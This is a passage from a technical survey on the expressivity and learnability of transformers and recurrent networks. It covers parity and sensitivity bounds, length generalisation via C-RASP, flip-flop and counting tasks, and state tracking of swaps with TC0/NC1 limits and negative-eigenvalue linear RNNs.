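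Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, used this measure to prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. In such a transformer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer, and each head's output there is a ratio of two expressions that are linear in the input symbols. The answer therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree, and a known theorem limits the average sensitivity of such functions to about √n, apart from logarithmic factors. One layer can still compute majority, whose average sensitivity reaches that limit. Chiang and Cholak computed parity with two layers, so two is the minimum.

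A drawback of their two-layer network is that its positional encoding, i/n, changes with the length of the string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer construction. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use four layers, and their version also works with the causal mask of a language model and without layer normalisation. Training would still be unlikely to produce anything close to it, since one entry of its positional encoding is i¹⁰, which reaches 10³⁰ at position 1,000.

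### Why training misses the solutions

Hahn's 1/n bound cannot fully explain why transformers rarely learn parity, because it also applies to the first-bit function, which they learn easily. They do have trouble extending the first-bit function to longer strings. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of length 10, accuracy at length 1,000 was hardly better than guessing. This happens because attention to the first symbol is diluted as the string grows. If that symbol's attention score exceeds the others by 5, it receives 94% of the attention among 10 symbols but only 13% among 1,000. Multiplying all scores by log n solved the problem completely. An explanation of the parity failure must also explain why parity has no such easy fix.

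Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give one in terms of average sensitivity. Their first main result is a lower bound for a transformer that computes f:

C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ asₙ(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

C is a constant that grows with the size of the weights and positional encodings, and H is the number of heads per layer. Blowup(x) measures how much layer normalisation magnifies activations on the string x, multiplied across layers, and E is the average over all strings. The right-hand side does not grow for majority and first-bit, but for parity it grows roughly as √(n/log n), so either the weights and encodings or the magnification must grow with the length of the string. Multiplying the first layer's attention scores by log n does not increase C, so the remedy for first-bit does not help with parity. The large positional encodings of Kozachinskiy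 and colleagues are consistent with the bound, because they increase C.

The second result concerns sharpness, which is how much the output changes after a small random change to the weights. Let T be the transformer with weights θ, and let Δ be a random change of size ρ:

S(ρ, n) = E[(T with weights θ + Δ − T with weights θ)²]

The average is over strings of length n and over directions of Δ. For a transformer with L layers and width d, where d is greater than 12L and the outputs are −1 or +1, Hahn and Rofin prove that

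lim(ρ→0) lim inf(n→∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf(n→∞) asₙ(T)/n − L·exp(−Ω(d))

Ω(d) stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to d, so the last term is negligible in a wide network. The order of the limits matters. The strings grow first, and then the change in the weights shrinks. For parity, asₙ/n is 1, so the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 for every string, whatever its parity. So however slightly one disturbs the weights of a transformer that computes parity, it will fail on long enough strings. For majority and first-bit, asₙ/n tends to 0, so the theorem does not predict this fragility.

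By the first result, a transformer of bounded size can be highly sensitive only if layer normalisation magnifies very small differences. Suppose the entries of a vector differ by about a millionth, and layer normalisation multiplies those differences by a million. A random change of 0.001 to the biases just before it makes the entries differ by about a thousandth, so layer normalisation now multiplies by only about a thousand, and the original signal is lost in the noise. The disturbed network must therefore have a much lower average sensitivity. Two functions whose average sensitivities differ that much cannot agree on most strings, so the outputs must have changed considerably.

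Chiang and Cholak's oscillating weight was therefore not a quirk of their design. Solutions for parity are isolated in parameter space, so even a network very close to one fails once the strings are long enough.

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction on small two-layer transformers, which they trained separately at each length from 4 to 30. They measured sharpness only in runs that had learned the function.

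| Function | Average sensitivity | Increase in sharpness per added symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0.050 |
| Majority | about √n | 0.0018 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.00006 |

Sharpness grew 28 times as fast for parity as for majority, and reached the theoretical value of 1 at about 30 symbols. In training runs on 25-symbol strings, it rose sharply when the loss fell to zero. These runs also show that transformers sometimes learn parity when all strings have the same short length.

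The theory covers only the shape of the loss around a solution, for encoders without a causal mask and in the limit of very long strings. It doesn't prove that gradient descent can't reach such a solution.

Hahn and Rofin also show why theories of expressivity had not predicted the problem. If we mark every 1 for which more than half of the string's 1s occur at or before its position, the number of 1s is odd exactly when most of them are marked. In 1011, the second and third of the three 1s are marked, so the parity is odd. Parity can therefore be computed by taking a majority over the results of other majorities. Transformers learn majority easily, so under any theory that lets a network apply one learnable step after another, parity should be easy too. Each of the two majority steps contributes a factor of √n to the sensitivity, which gives n when multiplied.

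Writing out intermediate steps removes the sensitivity. If a transformer writes the running parity after each symbol, every step computes tᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ₋₁, which depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin trained an encoder-decoder transformer this way, and its sharpness stayed low even with around 300 symbols. But low sharpness doesn't guarantee length generalisation. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers wrote such steps and still failed on longer strings, perhaps because the model must still find the right xᵢ at an unfamiliar position at each step.

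### When low sensitivity helps

If sensitive functions occupy so little of the space of possible weights, transformers should favour insensitive ones even when both kinds fit the training data. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) had already reported this bias in experiments, and a weaker one in LSTMs.

When weights were drawn at random from a wide range, untrained transformers were far more likely than untrained LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the initial weights that practitioners normally use, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. Both were then trained on 1,000 strings of 40 symbols with random labels, so there was no rule to discover. Both began with insensitive functions and moved towards more sensitive ones as they fitted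 more of the labels. Once they fitted all the labels, the transformers computed less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

This preference hurts on parity but helps on sparse rules, which depend on only a few of the symbols. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the two cases using 30,000 training strings of 40 symbols each. On full parity, LSTMs generalised well and transformers struggled to fit even the training data. On the parity of just four of the 40 symbols, which the network had to identify from the training data, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted all the training strings but scored close to 50% on new ones.

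The transformers learned the four-symbol rule perfectly even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they were not fitting the wrong ones, although some began to memorise them after much longer training. LSTMs memorised the wrong labels from the start. The results were similar for ten random rules, each depending on five of 50 symbols, with 10% of labels wrong. Transformers learned all ten, while LSTMs fitted the training data but stayed below about 75% accuracy on new strings.

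A bias towards functions with low average sensitivity may explain why a model would learn the clean four-symbol rule rather than one that reproduces the label errors. The clean rule has an average sensitivity of 4. Flipping 10% of its labels at random over all possible strings would raise the average sensitivity to about 9.8, because many neighbouring strings would then have different labels.

Bhattamishra and colleagues do not regard this as a full explanation. An obvious alternative is that attention can pick out four fixed positions directly, whereas a recurrent network must track its position in the string. A machine that reads one symbol at a time needs two states for full parity but many more for sparse parity. In some experiments with strings of varying length, the two architectures performed about equally well on comparable tasks, which is hard to explain by a general preference for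 insensitive functions. The transformers also did not consistently end with lower sensitivity when trained to classify the sentiment of real sentences.

Transformers' advantage on sparse rules also has limits. They learned the four-symbol parity from 2,500 examples but overfitted with 1,000, and they did not generalise well when five of 100 symbols were relevant. LSTMs learned parity without difficulty when four of 20 symbols were relevant.

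Hahn and Rofin later linked the preference for less sensitive functions to the sharpness of the loss. They trained transformers on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and recorded how the networks labelled the rest. The training labels and the networks' labels together made a completed function, which was less sensitive than the original. New transformers trained on all the labels of a completed function also ended in flatter regions of the loss landscape than those trained on the original.

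### How the difficulty grows with degree

Between a four-symbol rule and full parity lies a range of functions, which Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, order by degree. Any function of a binary string is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of its symbols. The degree D is the size of the largest subset in the sum, and the sparsity ω is the number of subsets. If symbols and answers are −1 or +1, the parity of a subset is simply a product, and the majority of three symbols is

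½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

This function has degree 3 and sparsity 4. Its average sensitivity is the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by the size of its subset, which gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. This matches the count over the eight strings. Full parity has sparsity 1 but degree n.

Lintilhac and Shaikh build a transformer for functions of this kind. The first layer averages the symbols in each subset and looks up whether that average corresponds to an odd or even sum, and the second layer adds up the results. They prove that the sharpness of this network is at most proportional to ω·D³, so doubling the degree D raises the bound eightfold. From this they derive an upper limit on the error on new strings, assuming that training finds a solution at least as flat as theirs and with weights no larger overall. In their experiments, the trained networks were about a hundred times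 better on both measures.

The prediction was tested by training small transformers on 8,192 examples of functions with degrees from 1 to 5. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with degree, and faster still when the functions had more components. Degree 5 was the highest at which training converged, and training took many times longer there than at lower degrees.

The exact size of the limit is less informative. In one favourable case, with degree 2 and strings of 20 symbols, the limit becomes meaningful at 8,192 examples only if Lintilhac and Shaikh estimate one of its terms by experiment. The fully mathematical version needs about two billion examples to become meaningful, but there are only about a million different strings of that length.

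For full parity, their upper bound on the error grows exponentially with string length if the transformer answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the running parity, because each written step has degree 2. The true error can be much lower than an upper bound, so the exponential growth doesn't prove that single-pass training must fail. The linear bound is more useful, since Hahn and Rofin had shown that parity is hard to learn in one pass but had not proved that intermediate steps make it easier.

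## Counting, and remembering the last value written

Two tasks that are less sensitive than parity divide the architectures differently. Both use strings of the letters a, b and e. The majority task is to decide whether b occurs at least as often as a. The flip-flop task, named after the circuit that stores one bit, is to give the final value of a one-bit memory. Reading a sets the memory to 0, b sets it to 1, and e leaves it unchanged. For aaabee, the majority answer is no because a occurs more often than b, but the flip-flop answer is 1 because b wrote the last value.

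Average sensitivity grows only as √n for majority and doesn't grow at all for flip-flop. In flip-flop, only changes to the last write or the e's after it can affect the answer, and a random string has 1.5 such symbols on average, whatever its length. The sensitivity theory therefore gives no reason to expect trouble with either task.

Majority and flip-flop suit different kinds of memory. Shuffling a string never changes its majority, so an attention head can average over all the symbols without losing relevant information, whereas a recurrent network needs a count that can grow without limit. For flip-flop, a recurrent network needs only one bit, which each write replaces, while an attention head has to find the latest write among all the other symbols.

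### Tasks with a counting program

RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to inputs longer than those in training on exactly those algorithmic tasks that have a simple program in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts how programs can use positions. They supported this with experiments but had no proof. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

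Huang, Yang and colleagues, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed both problems with a language called C-RASP. At each position i, a C-RASP program can check the current symbol, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Its answer is the last truth value it computes at the last position. Majority takes three lines:

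```
A(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold a
B(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold b
M(i) := B(i) ≥ A(i)
```

On the string abbe, A ends at 1 and B at 2, so the answer is yes. A transformer can follow this program closely. Heads that attend equally to all positions produce A/i and B/i, and the feed-forward network compares them. Dividing both counts by the same number doesn't change which is larger, so averaging is harmless here, although it is a serious problem for parity.

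Huang and colleagues also allow conditions such as "the previous position" or "every second position", which a transformer can check if it has positional encodings. They prove that flip-flop has no C-RASP program even with these additions. Suppose there were a program F that is true whenever the last write was b. One more line could then count the b's that come directly after a position where F is true. This count would be at least 1 exactly when the string contains two b's with nothing but e's between them. Krebs proved in 2008 that a more powerful counting logic cannot express that property. Huang and colleagues extended his result to the additional conditions, so F cannot exist.

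C-RASP has difficulty identifying the last write because it can compare two counts only at the same position. To confirm that a b at position 40 was the last write, a program would have to compare the number of a's up to position 40 with the number up to the end.

For tasks that do have a program, Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner eventually generalises. For each n, the learner considers transformers with room for n symbols that are correct on all inputs of up to n/2 symbols, and picks one with the lowest complexity, or very nearly the lowest. Complexity here covers the number of layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions. Beyond some value of n, the chosen transformer is correct at all lengths up to n. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and the learner rejects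 each wrong one once n/2 reaches a length where it makes a mistake.

Real training uses only a sample of the short inputs and isn't guaranteed to find the simplest solution. The theorem also doesn't show that training must fail when no program exists. Its predictions therefore have to be tested by experiment. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right. They had found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages in an existing benchmark and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four, which include flip-flop. In earlier work, LSTMs had done well on all 17.

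Older measures of complexity predicted these results less well. By one standard measure, brackets nested up to twelve deep have complexity 12 and flip-flop has complexity 2, yet transformers generalised on the brackets. A C-RASP program for the brackets only has to check that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 12 and ends at 0. Theory and experiment agree impressively well, although the longest test strings were only three times the training length.

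### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough, without giving its value. The length depends on how large the constants in the learner's programs can be. For example, the rule 11·B ≥ 10·A agrees with majority on every string with up to 20 a's and b's in total, and first disagrees with it on ten b's and eleven a's, so shorter training strings cannot rule it out. Larger constants allow rules that are even closer to majority, and ruling those out takes longer strings. Chen, Ma and Li proved in 2025 that this growth is moderate for one-layer programs. For majority, strings up to a length proportional to the square of the largest constant are enough.

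Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived a bound for transformers themselves. If two one-layer transformers agree to within an error ε on all strings up to length N, they agree to within a constant multiple of ε at every length, where N is at most proportional to the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest difference between the highest attention score and any lower one. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the positional encodings, |Σ| is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back the model can pick out individual positions. Halving the permitted error multiplies the second term by 4, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128.

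The proof replaces each long string with a short one in which the symbols receiving attention occur in nearly the same proportions. Both transformers then give nearly the same outputs on the short string as on the long one, so if they agree on short strings, they must also agree on long ones.

Izzo and colleagues tested the trend with a variation on majority. The target was sin(ω·(c₀ − c₁)/(c₀ + c₁)), where c₀ and c₁ are the counts of two of the symbols. As the test strings grew, the error levelled off, at a lower value when the training strings were longer and at a higher value when ω was larger. A large ω makes the target swing back and forth as the proportion changes, much as parity does. These experiments support the direction of the bound but not its exponents, which may be much larger than necessary.

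*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of an arbitrary C-RASP program, since these programs can nest one count inside another. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether two programs ever disagree, by testing them on every string up to that length. But C-RASP can encode equations in whole numbers. For example, a program can accept only strings in which the number of z's equals the number of x's times the number of y's. Deciding whether a program accepts any string is therefore as hard as deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can do that for every equation.

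The situation is better for transformers that also round numbers inside attention. They can count only up to a fixed threshold, and Yang and colleagues prove that strings of exponential length are sufficient for them and sometimes necessary. A program that accepts strings with exactly one million a's needs only about 20 binary digits for its constant, but it accepts no string shorter than a million symbols. Majority falls outside this class because it compares two counts that have no upper limit.

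Later work studies how much training data is needed. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) proves that for one-layer and threshold-counting programs, the number of training examples needed is exponential in the size of the smallest program. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds for fixed-precision transformers with several layers and leaves open the problem of finding bounds for gradient training. All these results are worst-case, so a particular task can be much easier. They suggest one reason why transformers with enough capacity for a task still fail on long inputs: the training strings may have been too short to rule out the wrong algorithms.

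### Finding one symbol among thousands

The dilution of attention that affected the first-bit function also matters for flip-flop. If one token's score exceeds all the others by 5, its share of the attention among n tokens is

e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1)

If one token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, softmax gives it 75% of the attention among 50 tokens but only 3% among 5,000. Its weight before normalisation is e⁵, or about 148, times that of each other token in both cases, but 4,999 small weights add up to far more than one large weight.

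The usual remedy is again to multiply scores by the logarithm of the input length. A score advantage of 5 among 50 tokens equals 1.28 × ln 50, so at 5,000 tokens the advantage becomes 1.28 × ln 5,000, or 10.9, and the token receives 91% of the attention. This works only if the factor, here 1.28, is greater than 1. If it is exactly 1, the token keeps about half of the attention at every length, and if it is smaller, the token's share still shrinks toward zero. Izzo and colleagues distinguish the same three cases for attention to nearby tokens, and note that without rescaling these tokens always lose influence as the input grows.

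Rescaling is not enough for flip-flop, which has no C-RASP program even though Huang and colleagues include rescaling in their model of a transformer. Suppose that a single attention head adds 5 to the score of every a or b and subtracts a penalty m for each step of distance, so that recent writes count for more. If the string contains many a's followed by one b, the b must outweigh all the a's together, which requires m to be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. With m = 0.7, the distance penalty cancels the advantage of 5 after about seven steps. The last write has about 70% of the attention that it shares with the e's after five e's, but only 0.006% after twenty. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor does not change the distance at which the advantage is cancelled.

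A transformer with more heads and layers has other ways to solve the task. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, prove that small transformers can compute flip-flop, but those they trained failed to extrapolate reliably, although the task is simple for recurrent models. They give two theoretical reasons for the failure: soft attention becomes diluted, and hard attention depends on very small differences between positional encodings. If a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 5,000 positions, neighbouring positions differ by 0.0002.

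Opper, Fernandez and colleagues also give two causes for the failures on flip-flop in *Understanding Attention Glitches with Threshold Relative Attention*. Attention cannot completely remove irrelevant tokens, and learned preferences for certain distances can raise the score of an irrelevant token, especially at distances that did not occur in training. They tested this explanation with a modified form of attention and report that both problems underlie the failures.

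A larger test has several variables that the input repeatedly reassigns, which is equivalent to several flip-flops in parallel. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) places this task second of four levels of difficulty. The models had 275 million parameters and trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers without positional encodings began to fail just beyond the training length, while those with RoPE worked up to about ten times that length. Gated DeltaNet remained perfect up to 64,000 assignments, and models that combined it with attention were nearly perfect.

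Gated DeltaNet succeeds because of the form of its update. If every write uses the same key, setting β to 1 erases the old value completely before the new one is added. For an e, the memory stays unchanged if β is 0, nothing is written and decay is turned off. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that one layer is enough.

The transformers' failure is harder to interpret because they also failed to extrapolate on a control task in which no variable ever changed its value. Overwriting therefore can't be the only cause, and part of the problem may be finding the right variable in a very long input. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all performed strongly when variables took on new values, so the result doesn't mean that large language models can't do such tasks.

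### Counters in recurrent networks

A network that overwrites well does not necessarily count well. A standard LSTM can do both because it has separate gates for keeping old content and adding new content:

cₜ = fₜ⊙cₜ₋₁ + iₜ⊙zₜ

To count, the cell sets both gates to 1 and sets z to +1 for b, −1 for a and 0 for e. The sign of c then shows whether b or a has occurred more often. To store the last value written, the cell sets f to 0 at each write and to 1 otherwise.

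The variant described earlier, with a single gate g, replaces f with g and i with 1 − g. Each new state is then a weighted average of the old state and the new content. If z lies between −1 and 1, so does c, and the total cannot grow beyond that range. GRUs have the same limitation, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed in 2018. Even a counter without this limitation needs enough numerical precision. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a counter that adds 1 at a time stops at 256.

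Chang and Bisk (2025) tested whether networks that learn to count over short ranges can also count over longer ones, and found that linear RNNs did worse than classical ones. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, offer an explanation based on the gates. They compare Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that some of them helped to develop. An xLSTM can contain linear and nonlinear recurrent layers, and both kinds have separate gates for keeping stored information and adding new information.

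In Mamba-2, one quantity controls both writing and forgetting. Under Mamba-2's equations, a token that adds content with strength i also multiplies the old state by e^(−ai), where a is a learned constant. If a = 0.01 and every token adds 1, the total is about 73 after 128 tokens and 99.9 after 512, and it levels off at about 100.5. Such a network can count over its training length and still be unable to distinguish 1,000 tokens from 2,000. On the majority task, it would in effect report the more common symbol among the last few hundred tokens. Setting a to 0 would produce a true counter, but that part of the network could then never forget anything.

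Gated DeltaNet also has trouble counting, but for a different reason. The erasing step that makes it good at flip-flop also turns the total into a weighted average of old and new values when the model writes repeatedly under one key.

Hartl and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of up to 128 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 2,048. Besides majority, the tasks involved strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, or of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers. The table gives the best of five runs, in per cent. "Extended range" means that Gated DeltaNet's update could also reverse the sign of stored content.

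| Model | aⁿbⁿ, 2,048 | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, 2,048 | Majority, 512 | Majority, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, linear layers only | 89.2 | 93.2 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| xLSTM, both kinds of layer | 83.4 | 71.6 | 97.5 | 74.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 24.1 | 44.3 | 80.0 | 36.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 82.0 | 32.2 | 71.7 | 26.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended range | 98.3 | 23.3 | 77.6 | 31.7 |

The results on majority match the explanation well. All five models scored at least 99% at the training length, and at 2,048 symbols both versions of xLSTM scored about twice as high as the rest. However, a version of Gated DeltaNet scored best on aⁿbⁿ, which the explanation does not predict. The scoring is also unclear. Hartl and colleagues describe it as accuracy at the final position, but some models scored about 1% on parity, where guessing a single bit would give 50%. The differences between models are therefore more informative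 than the absolute scores.

Separate gates don't make a network a perfect counter either. Even the best xLSTM lost almost a quarter of its accuracy on the majority task at sixteen times the training length. Adding nonlinear layers made xLSTM slightly worse at counting but let it solve parity perfectly at every length tested.

Hartl and colleagues argue that this combination of abilities also helps on real data. They trained models with 400 million parameters on computer code, each with three attention layers out of 24, and measured how many programming problems each could solve in at least one of 64 attempts. After training on 100 billion tokens, xLSTM solved 15.8%, Gated DeltaNet 14.9% and Mamba-2 14.4%. In forecasting time series, xLSTM led at sizes from one to 40 million parameters, but not at 80 million.

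These margins are small, and the link to counting and state tracking is indirect. The extended range greatly improved Gated DeltaNet's state tracking in the synthetic tests and also improved the time-series forecasts, but it lowered the score on code from 14.9% to 13.1%. An advantage on synthetic tasks therefore does not reliably carry over to code, at least at this scale.

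## Tracking swaps: what each architecture can compute at any length

When a program overwrites a variable, a model tracking the program can discard the old value. A swap is harder to track because it discards nothing, so the result depends on every earlier update and on their order. Suppose five cups in a row hold balls A, B, C, D and E. Swapping the contents of cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4 turns ABCDE into CBADE, CBEDA and finally CDEBA. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the final arrangement is EDABC.

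State tracking means working out the current state of a system from its starting state and a sequence of updates. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that several familiar tasks include tracking the five cups as a special case. For example, people in a story may trade coins, and a program may swap the values of its variables. In chess, Black can swap two pieces in six moves while White moves one piece back and forth, so a model that follows games from a list of start and end squares must also be able to follow swaps. Standard chess notation may make the task easier because it names the piece.

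### Constant depth and logarithmic depth

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve at every input length. Besides "and", "or" and "not", these circuits may use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 when at least k of them are 1. In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains TC0 because a tree of such gates with logarithmic depth can replace each threshold gate.

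Composing swaps is in NC1 because a machine can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, and so combine a million swaps in twenty rounds. The updates of a linear RNN can be merged in the same way.

Barrington proved in 1986 that the task is also as hard as any problem in NC1. The key step is to express "and" through swaps. Suppose cups 1 and 2 swap when condition P is true, cups 2 and 3 swap when condition Q is true, and the moves are applied in the order P, Q, P, Q. If only one condition is true, its two swaps cancel. If both are true, ABC becomes CAB. So the row changes exactly when P and Q are both true.

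Larger formulas nest this trick, using the resulting rearrangements as the new moves. With three or four objects, the nested moves soon stop depending on order and always cancel, but with five, one can always choose moves that don't. Each level of nesting makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length. This makes tracking five objects NC1-complete, meaning that a constant-depth threshold circuit that could do it could be adapted to solve every problem in NC1.

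*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers lie in TC⁰. Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute each layer's sums, products and exponentials for all positions at once, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. The proof assumes logarithmic precision, meaning each number has at most a constant times log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to represent a position or an average over the whole input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

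Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 are different, no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups at every length in a single pass. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it, or even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. Parity is in TC0, so this limit does not explain why transformers have trouble with it.

Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for any architecture that is as easy to parallelise as a transformer, since TC0 consists of problems that enough processors can solve in constant time.

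### Shortcuts that work up to a fixed length

The limit applies to a single transformer that has to work at every length. If the length is fixed, a fairly shallow transformer can still track the cups. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of updates. Its most general construction works for every system with a finite number of states. It merges updates in pairs, layer by layer, so about seven layers of merging are enough for 100 updates.

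Some systems have shortcuts whose depth does not depend on the sequence length. These shortcuts rely on the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, published in 1965, which shows that any finite system can be broken into a chain of simple parts. If every part is either a rewritable memory or a counter that wraps around, a constant number of layers is enough. Swaps among three or four objects can be broken into such parts, but swaps among five cannot, and a constant-depth shortcut for them would imply that TC0 equals NC1.

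Ordinary training can find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 finite systems, using random sequences of 100 updates. On every system, including rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few for the models to memorise every possible input. But training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes rose and then fell.

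The solutions failed on unfamiliar inputs, even at the training length. To compute parity, a transformer can use attention to count the 1s and store the right answer for each count in its feed-forward network. Among 100 random bits, the count almost always lies between 35 and 65, so training gives hardly any information about the right answer for 80. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, LSTMs remained perfectly accurate, but the transformers' accuracy fell and was lowest for counts that had been rare in training.

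Longer sequences produce new counts and may also require more layers, since seven rounds of merging cover at most 128 updates. In tests on parity and nested brackets, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length, while the LSTMs again kept perfect accuracy. Shifting the positions at random during training helped but did not fully fix this, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause. The transformers also relied on frequent feedback. With five objects, they could fail to find a good solution when the training data left out most of the intermediate states, but LSTMs still learned the task.

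### Why Mamba shares the limit

Some recurrent models have the same limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that Mamba and S4, an earlier state space model, also lie in TC0 at logarithmic precision. The state of a linear RNN depends on products of its transition matrices, the Aₜ in the update Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + bₜ. If these matrices are diagonal, as in Mamba, multiplying them means multiplying the corresponding entries, and a constant-depth threshold circuit can multiply any number of entries at once. S4 uses the same matrix for every token, and such circuits can also compute the powers of a single matrix.

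A diagonal matrix scales each number in the state but never moves it to another position. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

To test the theory, Merrill and colleagues compared three tasks with 60 possible states each. The first uses the arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and is NC1-complete. The second combines rearrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5. Order matters in both, but the second task is in TC0. The third is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. The team trained models at increasing lengths and recorded the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy.

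One layer of either a nonlinear RNN or a linear RNN with a full transition matrix for each token was enough for all three tasks at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer for both tasks in which order matters. Theory predicts this for five objects but not for four. Either these models cannot express a constant-depth solution for four objects, or training doesn't find it.

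### A transition that swaps two entries

Full matrices are expensive, but a swap needs only a small departure from the identity matrix I. If we leave out decay, Gated DeltaNet multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1. For k = (1, −1)/√2, the two important cases are:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Effect on (3, 7) | Effect on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I − kkᵀ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
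| I − 2kkᵀ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (7, 3) | (−1, 1) |

With β = 1, the matrix replaces both entries with their average. With β = 2, it swaps them. The matrix swaps entries i and j of a longer state when β = 2 and k has 1/√2 in position i, −1/√2 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line. Both matrices leave (1, 1) unchanged, so each has an eigenvalue of 1. The other eigenvalue is 1 − β, which is 0 for the averaging matrix and −1 for the swap. The original design keeps β between 0 and 1, which rules out negative eigenvalues. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) raises the upper limit to 2.

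They also prove that a linear RNN with finite precision cannot compute parity if all the eigenvalues of its transitions are non-negative real numbers. For example, the state might be a single number h that starts at 0 and becomes a·h + b after each 1 in the input. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the input 1111… produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. The state approaches 2 and eventually stops changing, so the network can no longer distinguish an odd number of 1s from an even number. If a is −1 instead, the state alternates between 1 and 0 for as long as the input lasts.

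A diagonal matrix with a negative entry is enough for parity. Counting modulo 3 requires a non-triangular matrix, so Mamba's diagonal matrices cannot do it, whatever the signs of their entries. A single matrix of the form I − 2kkᵀ performs only one swap, but rearranging five objects can take four. Grazzi and colleagues prove that products of several such matrices let a linear RNN track any system with a finite number of states.

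Diagonal linear RNNs trained with the larger range on parity sequences of up to 40 symbols were perfect on sequences of up to 256, whereas the original versions did no better than chance. In language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the change did not make training unstable, and the models performed about as well overall as the original designs. DeltaNet, the version of Gated DeltaNet without decay, became better at predicting code and mathematics. Olmo Hybrid uses the larger range, but Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not.

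### Why training can miss the exact solution

A trained model may fail to track swaps at some lengths even if its architecture can express them at every length. Mishra and colleagues trained several models to track rearrangements of three objects over sequences of 128 updates. Gated DeltaProduct, which applies two matrices of the kind above per token, was nearly perfect up to 256 updates but failed on longer sequences. A GRU and the team's own nonlinear RNN with a matrix state stayed above 99% accuracy up to 512 updates.

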